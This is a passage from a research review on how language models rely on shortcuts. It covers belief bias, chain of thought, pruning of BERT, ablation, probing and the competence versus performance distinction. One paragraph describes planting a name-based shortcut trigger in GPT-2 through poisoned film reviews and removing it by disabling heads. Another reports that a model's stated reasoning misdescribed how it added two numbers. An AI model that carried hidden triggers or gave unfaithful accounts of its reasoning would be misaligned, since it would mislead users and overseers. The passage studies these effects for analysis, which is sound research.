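The scores rose in all three families. The Mistral and T5 pairs are the cleaner comparisons, since OpenAI may have changed more than the tuning between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Tuning also strengthened another human bias in GPT-3.5 and Mistral, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble worth more on average.

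A base model can have a belief score near 0 without reasoning logically, because a model that gives every argument the same answer also scores 0. Within the GPT-3 family, the more accurate versions had higher belief scores. Tuning may have taught the models to attempt the task, which allowed plausibility to influence their answers. The score also leaves out arguments whose believability conflicts with their validity, where relying on belief causes the most errors.

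Some evidence suggests that tuning can also weaken a bias. When Itzhak and colleagues asked base GPT-3 to choose between products, it picked the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. They describe this as exceptional among their models, so tuning had apparently weakened the preference. GPT-4, in its March 2023 version, judged 84% of the syllogisms correctly. Its belief scores, 0.07 on valid arguments and 0.49 on invalid ones, were lower than those of both versions of GPT-3.5. But OpenAI never made GPT-4's base version public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether tuning was responsible.

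### When models write out their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. In their HANS results, it raised average accuracy by about five points on the hard half and lowered it by about three on the easy half. The gains they highlight include Llama 2 13B's rise from 0.8% to 41.7% on the hard constituent items. But the model's accuracy on the easy constituent items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so its average across the two stayed just below 50%.

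With written steps, GPT-4's accuracy on the hard half of the constituent items rose from 80.0% to 94.0%, while its accuracy on the easy half barely changed. On the hard subsequence items, however, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. The added negations lowered the eight models' average accuracy about as much with written steps (11.5 points) as without them (12.4 points).

These models had no special training in reasoning. Models that do have it mostly show less position bias on factual questions, and written steps greatly reduce the effect of plausibility on syllogisms. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested whether reasoning also helps with sentence structure. The test sentences had nested clauses, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and some had as many as six. Some sentences described plausible events. Others had the same structure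 but swapped the verbs to describe implausible events, such as a mailman seating a waiter.

At six nested clauses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had these accuracies, with plausible sentences first and implausible ones second:

| Questions about | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what | 80.9 / 43.0 | 94.6 / 91.9 |
| Number of participants, and links between clauses | 55.7 / 57.4 | 84.1 / 71.0 |
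| Causes and consequences | 18.0 / 15.6 | 58.8 / 60.8 |

Reasoning almost removed the effect of plausibility on who-did-what questions. On the second type of question, it created a 13-point gap between plausible and implausible sentences where there had been none, and Claude's gap was 9 to 18 points at every level of nesting. Overthinking may be part of the explanation, since in some transcripts Claude and DeepSeek-R1 counted the participants correctly, then continued reasoning and changed their answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and the DeepSeek models, reasoning improved accuracy more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

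Many of the implausible sentences also have awkward runs of verbs, such as "pedaled past whistled at taxied", which may make them harder regardless of their meaning. That could explain part of the gaps, but not why reasoning removes one gap and creates another in the same model.

On the questions about rivers and mountains, letting Qwen3 models reason first raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points and made their answers agree with their own figures more often, by about the same amount. If the models had recalled both figures and compared them, agreement should have been close to 100%. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to justify it. In other cases, the models recalled different figures from those they gave when asked directly. These cases count as disagreement even if the model compared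 the new figures correctly, so the measure somewhat overstates how often reasoning models fail to use the figures they recall.

An explanation can also leave out the shortcut that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the experiment shows that such explanations can be wrong, but not that steps written before an answer have no effect on it.

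In *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, Yamaguchi (2026) compared the probability of each possible next token with and without the model's written reasoning in the prompt, then boosted the tokens that the reasoning had made more likely. This improved accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks without further training. It also made the answers depend more on the content of the reasoning, which Yamaguchi confirmed by replacing the model's own reasoning with correct or random reasoning. The improvement suggests that models ordinarily answer partly from the question itself, even after writing out better grounds for an answer.

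## Whether shortcuts and general rules share one network

Researchers can also prune a trained network to find out whether a general rule competes with a shortcut or builds on it. Pruning means switching off as much of the network as possible while keeping its answers roughly the same. The part that remains is a subnetwork.

### How pruning works

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on MNLI for five passes through the data, then pruned it. They gave each attention head and MLP a mask value, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its output with its average output. BERT has 144 heads, too many to try every combination, so they let the mask values vary between 0 and 1 and adjusted them with an algorithm. The algorithm favored masks that reproduced the full model's answers and switched off the required share of components. At the end, they rounded each value to 0 or 1.

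The weights stay frozen, so a subnetwork can only use what the trained model already computes. Choosing the mask could still, in principle, teach the network something new, but according to *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which uses a similar method, such a mask learns little of the task itself.

### Two predictions about BERT

The idea of competing subnetworks comes from research on delayed generalisation, or "grokking", in which a network learns its training examples long before it gets new ones right. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a small network on lists of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network had to learn. It soon got all 1,000 training examples right but did no better than chance on new lists. Much later,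 its accuracy on new lists jumped to 100%.

At the same moment, the number of neurons needed to reproduce the network's answers fell by orders of magnitude, to six or eight. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a small subnetwork that followed a general rule had taken over from a large one that only fitted the training examples.

BERT's accuracy follows a similar pattern during training, levelling off early on ordinary MNLI pairs and rising later on HANS. If BERT also contains competing subnetworks, those that pass HANS should share few attention heads with those that fail it, and the part of the network BERT needs should shrink as it starts to pass. If the general rule builds on the shortcut, the subnetworks should share more heads and the part BERT needs should grow.

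### The heuristic core

Bhaskar and colleagues pruned BERT 12 times from different random starting points, removing about half of the network's components each time. All 12 subnetworks came within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS varied widely, ranging from 4.1% to 50.2% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The subnetwork that scored 50.2% on these "if" pairs got only 19.5% of subject-object swaps right. Another got 41.4% of the swaps right but only 18.0% of the "if" pairs.

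When the researchers removed 70% of the components, almost all the subnetworks failed on nearly every kind of misleading item. The subnetworks still got 74–76% of ordinary MNLI pairs right.

Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in every subnetwork of both sizes. Twelve random selections of 30% of the heads would almost never share a head (144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008). But this is a weak comparison, because every subnetwork was pruned to imitate the same model. Pruning would keep the most useful heads each time, even if a separate general rule existed elsewhere.

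The researchers also measured BERT's effective size during fine-tuning, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within three points of the full model's. It hardly changed for ordinary pairs but rose steeply for HANS as BERT began to pass, the opposite of what happened in the network that multiplied three numbers. The same nine heads were already present just before the rise. This is evidence against a small general subnetwork taking over, but a large separate one could also have produced the increase.

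Ablation provides a better test, because removing a shortcut shouldn't harm a general rule that runs separately. These are BERT's accuracies, in percent, after the researchers switched off particular core heads:

| Heads switched off | MNLI | Subject-object swaps | Misleading prepositional phrases | "If" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| One in layer 2 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 |
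| One in layer 3 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 |
| One in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 |
| All three | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 |
| One in layer 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 |

Switching off a single head outside the core lowered accuracy on swaps by only half a point on average. BERT's ability to recognise swaps therefore depends on heads that also appear in subnetworks without that ability. This is the best evidence for the building-on reading.

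### Why removing the core doesn't reveal a concept

Without the three early heads, BERT answered "entailment" for about 96% of the swaps, as the word-overlap shortcut predicts. If these heads alone had implemented the shortcut, removing them should have weakened it, but BERT's answers came to match it almost completely.

The heads' attention patterns suggest an explanation. Four of the nine core heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, and most of the others attend to neighbouring words or to the marker that separates the sentences. To detect that the doctor and the president have changed places, a model first has to match "doctor" in one sentence with "doctor" in the other. The shortcut requires only this match, while the general rule also requires checking each word's role, so a head that matches words is useful for both.

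Developers therefore can't make BERT more reliable by deleting its heuristic core. Whatever BERT has learned about entailment takes some of its input from the attention heads in that core, so the rest of the network doesn't contain a complete concept of entailment.

Shortcuts and general rules may also compete within BERT. Switching off the core head in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" pairs from 33.0% to 41.1%, and the best subnetwork scored 50.2% on them with half the heads removed. Neither score is clearly better than guessing between two answers, so these changes may only have made BERT less likely to answer "entailment".

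### When a shortcut can be removed

The pattern was similar but weaker in RoBERTa, where 11 heads appeared in all the subnetworks. Removing the most important of them lowered accuracy on misleading prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%. Results were mixed in GPT-2, a small 2019 model that predicts the next word. Switching off one shared head raised accuracy on "if" pairs from 47.4% to 57.6%, and switching off another lowered it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had also learned shortcuts that favour "contradiction".

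Some shortcuts can be removed with little effect on the model's other performance on the task. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on film reviews, after adding one actor's name to a small share of the positive reviews and another actor's name to a small share of the negative ones. Inserting the name linked to the opposite sentiment into a review then lowered accuracy by 30 points on average. Switching off a few attention heads in the last layers reduced this loss to 6 points and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point.

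Whether a shortcut can be removed may depend largely on whether the correct rule uses the same information. A model can tell whether a reviewer liked a film without using the names of its actors, so a general rule doesn't need the planted cue. But to compare two sentences, a model has to identify the words they share, which the shortcut also uses.

The way researchers prune also affects what they find. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for subnetworks that imitated the full model. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) instead reports a search for subnetworks that follow a particular rule. Its small transformers, trained from scratch, learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "The cats that don't sleep do purr" begins with "do". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which in this sentence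 is "don't". Both rules fitted all the training sentences.

Partway through training, one network got 30% of the sentences that distinguish the rules right. The researchers used 100 such sentences to choose the mask and found a subnetwork that got all of them right, as well as one that followed the simpler rule every time. They could still detect both subnetworks for most of training, even as the whole network came to follow the correct rule more often than the simpler one. They could no longer find a subnetwork for the simpler rule when the training data included sentences that only the correct rule could explain.

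This is good evidence that two rules can coexist in one network, although the two subnetworks may share heads. It also means that Bhaskar and colleagues' method, which wasn't designed to find a subnetwork that passes HANS, could have missed one in BERT.

### Evidence from larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalise differently. The closest test on models of about that size concerns long calculations instead of word overlap. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave four open models tasks such as multiplying long numbers and tracking a long series of actions, then compared the heads responsible for right steps with those responsible for wrong ones.

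In Qwen2.5-7B, right and wrong steps both relied on a few basic heads in early layers. They also shared six of the ten heads that contributed most to writing the answer in later layers. But apart from the basic heads, the heads that processed the information were almost entirely different. In the errors studied on one task, switching off any one of four wrong-answer heads raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6.

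Ruling out the model's first answer and letting it choose again barely improved accuracy on one task and lowered it on two others, so that alone doesn't explain the improvement. An automatic method for choosing which heads to switch off raised Qwen's average accuracy over seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. Supplying the exact positions of the errors raised the average to 61.3%.

In these models, shortcuts and general rules seem to share a core of components while other components compete. Several of Qwen's wrong-answer heads are in its first layer, so early heads are not always shared and later heads always removable, as the results for BERT, the actors' names and negation might suggest. These calculations can't show how a large model handles word overlap, because the tasks are too different.

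### Shared words in newer models' activations

Newer models' activations do show strong effects of shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether models represent sentences with the same meaning as more alike than sentences with the same words. Each test item has three parts:

- **Anchor:** "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
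- **Paraphrase:** "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- **Distractor:** "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The researchers turned each sentence into a single vector, either by averaging the activations of all its tokens or by taking those of the last token. They scaled every vector to length 1. A layer passes an item if the anchor a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor d. The success rate for a layer is

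SR = (number of items for which dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, d), dist(p, d)}) / (number of items)

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, suppose a layer represents the anchor as (1, 0), the paraphrase as (0.8, 0.6) and the distractor as (0.96, 0.28). The distance from anchor to paraphrase is √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63, from anchor to distractor √(0.04² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.28, and from paraphrase to distractor about 0.36. The layer fails this item because the closest pair is the anchor and distractor, which differ in whether the motorcycles are parked inside or outside the building. If it passes two of five such items, its success rate is 40%. Random distances would give about 33%, since each of the three pairs would be equally likely to be closest.

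Rizwan and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which are trained to place similar meanings close together. Errors caused by shared words occurred at every depth, though they became less common in later layers.

Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. In the second half, tuned models improved faster than base models but still often failed when a distractor changed only a detail or a relation, such as "inside" to "outside". The embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but they too struggled with changed details and relations.

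### What distance can and can't show

When an embedding model fails in this way, the failures directly affect search engines and similar tools, because they use the distances between its vectors. But a model that answers questions doesn't have to compare averaged vectors. Its attention heads can process "inside" and "outside" separately, and a small difference in the right direction can change its answer even if the sentences' averages are almost identical.

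Averaging also favours the distractor. The anchor and the distractor share all but one of their words, in the same order, so most of the activations being averaged are nearly the same. Using only the last token's activations avoids this problem, but a base model uses those to predict what comes next, which needn't require a summary of the sentence's meaning.

Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their probing results don't establish a causal mechanism. An experiment that edited facts stored in a model tested behaviour more directly. After an edit, the model's top answer changed for 56.6% of prompts about unrelated facts that were worded like the edited prompt, and for 49.3% of those worded differently. Similar wording therefore affects how far an edit spreads, but this doesn't show that models judge entailment by overlap.

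### What probing can establish

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examined whether models use the information that probes find, with scenarios like the car wash scenario. They trained probes to distinguish prompts with a hidden constraint from matched prompts without it. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

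The researchers then used activation patching, copying activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it unstated. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS. So probes can work similarly well on two models even when patching affects their answers very differently.

Even in Qwen, the probe may have detected the difference in wording between the two kinds of prompt rather than an idea of the constraint. The failure in GPT-OSS doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the researchers changed only the last token, one layer at a time.

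### What ablation can establish

Ablation can show that a component matters for a task, but showing that it matters for a particular reason also requires switching off other components for comparison. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison. In Qwen3 models, removing heads that appeared to have a role in logical reasoning did much more damage than removing randomly chosen heads that did not. In Mistral, both did severe damage, so researchers can infer little about the selected heads from that result.

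*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that many attention heads contribute to more than one part of a logical argument. If removing such a head lowers accuracy, the loss could come from its role in any of those parts. If accuracy doesn't fall, later heads may have compensated, as Eshuijs and colleagues note. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model never used the component.

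### What steering can establish

Steering and patching can show that a change in activations is enough to change an answer, as with the validity and plausibility directions. But an intervention can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, and it can carry information beyond the intended concept.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that switching off one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B harmed the model's arithmetic with clock times. The head's activations also contained readable information about the task, and restoring its normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest that the head signals whether to add or subtract.

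Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.21. In a control, where both prompts required the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying information about the prompt that was broader than the operation. None of the heads Quirke tested this way in three models cleanly transferred an operation, although other components might.

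A comparable test for entailment would copy a candidate state from an entailed pair into pairs with different words and sentence structures. If the state represents entailment, it should push the model towards "entailment" in all of them, and more strongly than a state from a pair that the model labels "entailment" only because the words overlap.

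## Whether a failure shows missing competence or only poor performance

When switching off some attention heads improves a model's answers, as it did for negated prompts, the model apparently had the means to do better. In such cases, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The distinction helps people avoid reading too much into a language model's failures, but they can also use it to explain away any failure.

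### From speakers to machines

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the speaker's actual use of it. Limited memory, distraction and slips affect performance, so a record of someone's speech is imperfect evidence of what they know. One of Chomsky's examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". In this example, the students recognised the boy, and the boy pointed out the man. English grammar allows the phrase, but it is very hard to follow. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to things like limited memory, not to a missing rule of grammar.

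Chomsky also warned that speakers can be wrong about their own knowledge. Someone may follow a rule perfectly but describe it badly or be unable to describe it. The same problem arises when researchers ask a model to judge sentences.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction, which psychologists already apply to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When they only have to watch puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they do know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky.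 Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, so the vocal tract couldn't fully explain the failure.

Most of Firestone's examples of machines come from image recognition. Some programs confidently label a pattern "crossword puzzle" when people see nothing in it. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can normally give any answer. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Other differences remain after such adjustments. Nine networks trained to detect whether two shapes were the same did little or no better than chance. People find this task trivial, and neither sharper eyesight nor a wider choice of answers explains their advantage.

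### A definition that fits a network

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Because this definition doesn't describe competence as knowledge, it avoids an argument about whether machines know anything.

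They call something an auxiliary factor if it lowers performance without being part of the capacity in question. They distinguish three kinds in language models: extra task demands, limits on how much the model can compute, and interference from another mechanism.

### Asking a model or measuring it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to test whether a model has learned English grammar. The direct way is to check whether it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The other is to ask the model about the sentences, for instance by numbering them 1 and 2 and asking which is better English. To answer, the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to a number, and a bias toward one position could by itself give it a low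 score.

Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on 735 pairs of sentences, as well as on predicting words and judging plausibility. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. The less a prompt resembled ordinary word prediction, the less its results agreed with those probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammar. Their prompts contained no worked examples, and adding some might have narrowed the gap between prompting and direct measurement.

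Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined whether extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Besides comparing probabilities with prompts, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. The problems included number patterns and trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50.)

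The less demanding method usually gave better results, though its advantage tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically reliable on three of the four tasks, all but the trick questions. The less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

Some of this pattern may not reflect hidden ability. A model that has learned nothing about number patterns will sometimes choose the right answer from a list by chance, but it will almost never write the right digits, so choosing will look better than writing even when the model has no ability to reveal. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% with either method. On that task, the trend was only just significant, and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance on the prompts whatever their size. So there is good evidence that prompts can hide grammatical ability,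 but weaker evidence that they hide more of it in smaller models.

Sentence probabilities are also a flawed measure of grammar, because they depend partly on how common the words are. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) therefore trained probes to distinguish good sentences from bad ones using a model's activations. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and prompting scored 56.1%, with sentence probabilities in between. He and colleagues suggest that the probes could serve as the ground truth for competence. This goes too far, because a probe can detect a difference that the model never uses, or learn surface patterns of its own. The researchers corrected for what a probe can learn from random vectors, but such vectors carry no information about words, so the correction can't rule out that a probe has only learned to spot bad pairs such as "mice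 was".

### Room to compute

A student who can't solve a problem in their head may solve it with pen and paper. Language models have a similar limit. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer immediately can only carry out a limited number of sequential steps. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that many problems need more steps than this. A chain of thought gives the model another pass through its layers for every token it writes.

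Qwen2.5-32B judged more of Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms correctly with a chain of thought than without one. Its weights were the same both times, so its direct answers understated what the network could do.

Writing out the steps might also help in another way, such as by changing how the model interprets the task. An experiment by Geiping and colleagues, which Millière and Rathkopf describe, avoids this complication. Their model can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. In one item, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps but has to get larger jars because something is too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Extra rounds also improved its scores on reasoning benchmarks.

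Whether this competence belongs to the network alone or to the network together with its notes is partly a matter of definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same question arises for people, who also think with notebooks and calculators. We would normally say that someone who can do long division only on paper can do long division. But if a company uses a model without leaving room for written steps, the model will still get the answers wrong.

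### A memorised answer in the way

A network can also fail at a task despite having a method that works, because something else interferes with that method. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other keep coming to mind instead.

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorised sums from its training data and also formed a circuit that could work out any sum. The memorised answers interfered with its results on new sums until a later phase of training removed them. So for a while, the network had a general method but still did badly on new sums.

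In such a small network, researchers could identify the general method. They have not identified a complete rule for entailment in a large language model, so anyone who claims that something interferes with such a rule has to rely on indirect evidence, such as ablations.

Millière and Rathkopf also suggest how to tell an auxiliary task demand from a flaw in the capacity. A failure counts against the capacity if the part of the system that causes it also helps produce the system's successes. A cause in any other part is auxiliary. We can apply the same criterion to attention heads that interfere with an answer.

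### Trained people and untrained models

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause is nested inside another. "Holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2 on such sentences by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. Without "near the cabinet", the models rarely got the inner verb wrong. With such a phrase, they did worse than chance on one type of sentence, in which a singular noun comes between two plural ones ("The keys that the man near the cabinets"). They usually gave "hold" a higher probability than "holds", although "man" is singular. In an earlier experiment in Italian, people did better than chance on such nested sentences, though they also found the inner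 verb harder than the outer one.

However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen gave models something comparable by putting examples in the prompt. According to Lappin's summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people when given two examples, and better on the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion weights did better than people on almost all of them. Both improved significantly with eight examples.

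Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the examples contributed. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that the prompt matters, because the models stayed the same. Two sentences can show a model what kind of sentence to expect, as practice does for people, but they can hardly teach it how English verbs agree with their subjects.

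Chomsky attributed some of people's errors to limited memory rather than missing competence, but this explanation is much less convincing for models. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that models have perfect access to a large amount of earlier text, whereas people's memory for it is limited. If a model picks the wrong verb with the whole sentence available, forgetting is an unlikely cause, though it could explain the same error in a person.

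Fair comparisons also need realistic human scores. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. On HANS, for example, even fairly careful crowdworkers made many mistakes.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If "abc" becomes "abe", then "mno" should become "mnq", because the last letter moves two places. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including ones like this. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar problems in its training data. *Response* (2023) describes a test in which both people and GPT-3 used a fictional alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j. There, if "xyl" becomes "xyw", then "fzt" should become "fzj". A model that can reason by analogy in general should do about as well with the new alphabet as with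 the old one.

Lewis and Mitchell tried several such alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), some with 2 to 20 letters out of place and others with symbols instead of letters. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all much less accurate with unfamiliar alphabets than with the usual one, while people did about equally well with both. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy.

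Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' difficulty was with counting. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to find a letter's place in a list and count on from there. Language models do this poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep count, but may find this easier because they can look back at the alphabet.

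Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each fictional alphabet, and they usually could. So the models understood the new order, which weakens the counting explanation but doesn't refute it, because finding an adjacent letter takes hardly any counting. The problems that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had difficulty with in *Response* combined a shuffled alphabet with a larger step. Analogies that use a shuffled alphabet but move only one place would be a clearer test, since counting couldn't easily explain a model's failure on them.

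### When an excuse should count

The main objection to applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models is that it could excuse any failure. If we can attribute failures with nested sentences to a lack of examples, and failures with letter strings to trouble with counting, we can probably find a similar explanation for any other failure. Saying that a model has a competence would then be empty, because no result could count against it.

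The objection is sound against excuses that nobody tests. An excuse deserves more weight if it meets three conditions:

- Researchers name the factor before the experiment that is supposed to reveal its effect.
- Removing the factor restores success on new items, which played no part in finding it.
- The restored success doesn't come from teaching the model the task.

The excuse for the babies' failure meets these conditions. Researchers suspected poor hand control, designed a test that needed no hand movements, and didn't teach the babies anything about gravity. For Nim, researchers blamed the vocal tract and removed the need for speech, but he still didn't succeed.

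Some explanations that attribute language models' failures to poor performance also hold up. A model that learned the name of a celebrity's parent in training often can't name the celebrity when asked about the parent. But according to van Duijn and colleagues, models can reverse such facts without difficulty when the prompt contains them. The prompt contains the fact but no instructions for reversing it, so the failure probably comes from how models store facts during training, rather than from not understanding how the two relations are connected.

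The condition about teaching is the most disputable. Almost any large network could learn almost any of these tasks with enough fine-tuning, so if the "ideal conditions" in the definition of competence included fine-tuning, almost every network would count as competent at almost all of them. Firestone is more lenient. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, many image networks label it "elephant", whereas people call it a cat. When researchers retrained networks on pictures whose textures were no clue to the object, the networks began to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that networks of this kind could always have used shape, but their original training didn't require it.

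The leniency makes sense when judging what a kind of network can learn, which helps developers predict whether better data would help. It makes less sense when judging whether a particular trained model already has a concept, because retraining changes that model. Developers need that second judgment to know what to expect from the model they have.

Examples in a prompt are a borderline case. They leave the weights unchanged, but a model can still learn from them. Researchers can limit this by choosing examples that show the format of the task without its difficult part. For instance, if simple sentences in the prompt improved a model's results on nested sentences, the examples could not have taught it to handle nesting.

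### Three failures put to the test

BERT's failure on HANS might be only poor performance if BERT already represented the relevant grammar and had just not learned to connect it with inference. Training on Min and colleagues' swapped pairs improved BERT's results, but it also taught BERT that word order can decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is part of the task. The performance explanation therefore fails for BERT's judgments of entailment. It works better for grammar, which BERT probably already represented for most constructions.

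BERT's heuristic core doesn't show that its failures are only poor performance either. The attention heads in that core help BERT recognise swapped sentences, so by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion they are part of the capacity and not outside interference.

**Late-layer heads under negation.** The case for treating this failure as only poor performance is stronger. Switching off attention in the later layers improves performance on negated prompts without teaching the model anything. It also barely affects accuracy on affirmative prompts, so attention in those layers isn't essential to the model's ordinary successes. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts on which they report the improvement. They could have chosen it using half of the questions, in all their wordings, and tested it on the other half.

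The improvement also closes only about a fifth to two fifths of the gap between negated and affirmative prompts, depending on the model, so interference can explain only some of the errors.

**Position bias** is the excuse that comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Researchers can suspect that the order of the options matters before they run a test, and they can cancel its effect on any new question by asking it in several orders. Reordering the options doesn't teach the model anything about the subject. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, most of the answers that became stable were right. The excuse doesn't cover questions that the model still can't answer correctly once the order has been balanced out, because the order wasn't hiding a right answer to them.

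However, the correction must not depend on the test's answers. Zhao and colleagues' threshold for GPT-3's classification of film reviews doesn't qualify, because they used the test's labels to find it and it might not work on new reviews.

### Whether a network has a competence apart from its behaviour

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. As Hu and Levy explain his argument, a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities it gives to the next word, so its behaviour directly reflects its competence and any failure is a failure of competence. On this view, more time can help a person recover from a mistake, but it doesn't help a model.

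Katzir wrote this in 2023, and the point about time hasn't held up well, because models now routinely do better when they can write more before answering. The point about fixed probabilities is correct but proves little. A pocket calculator is just as predictable, and it can still add when its display is broken. Similarly, a network can compute something correctly in its middle layers and lose the result before the output.

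Competence is harder to locate within the network. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. But both are outputs of the same network, and GPT-2's failures on nested sentences appeared in its probabilities.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, define competence by what the answers depend on inside the network. In "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", the verb should depend on whether the subject is plural and not on the phrase between the commas. Suppose that researchers can alter the network's representation of each of these properties separately. If the network is competent, altering the first should change the verb, and altering the second should not. Davies and colleagues measure this as

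C = average of S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))

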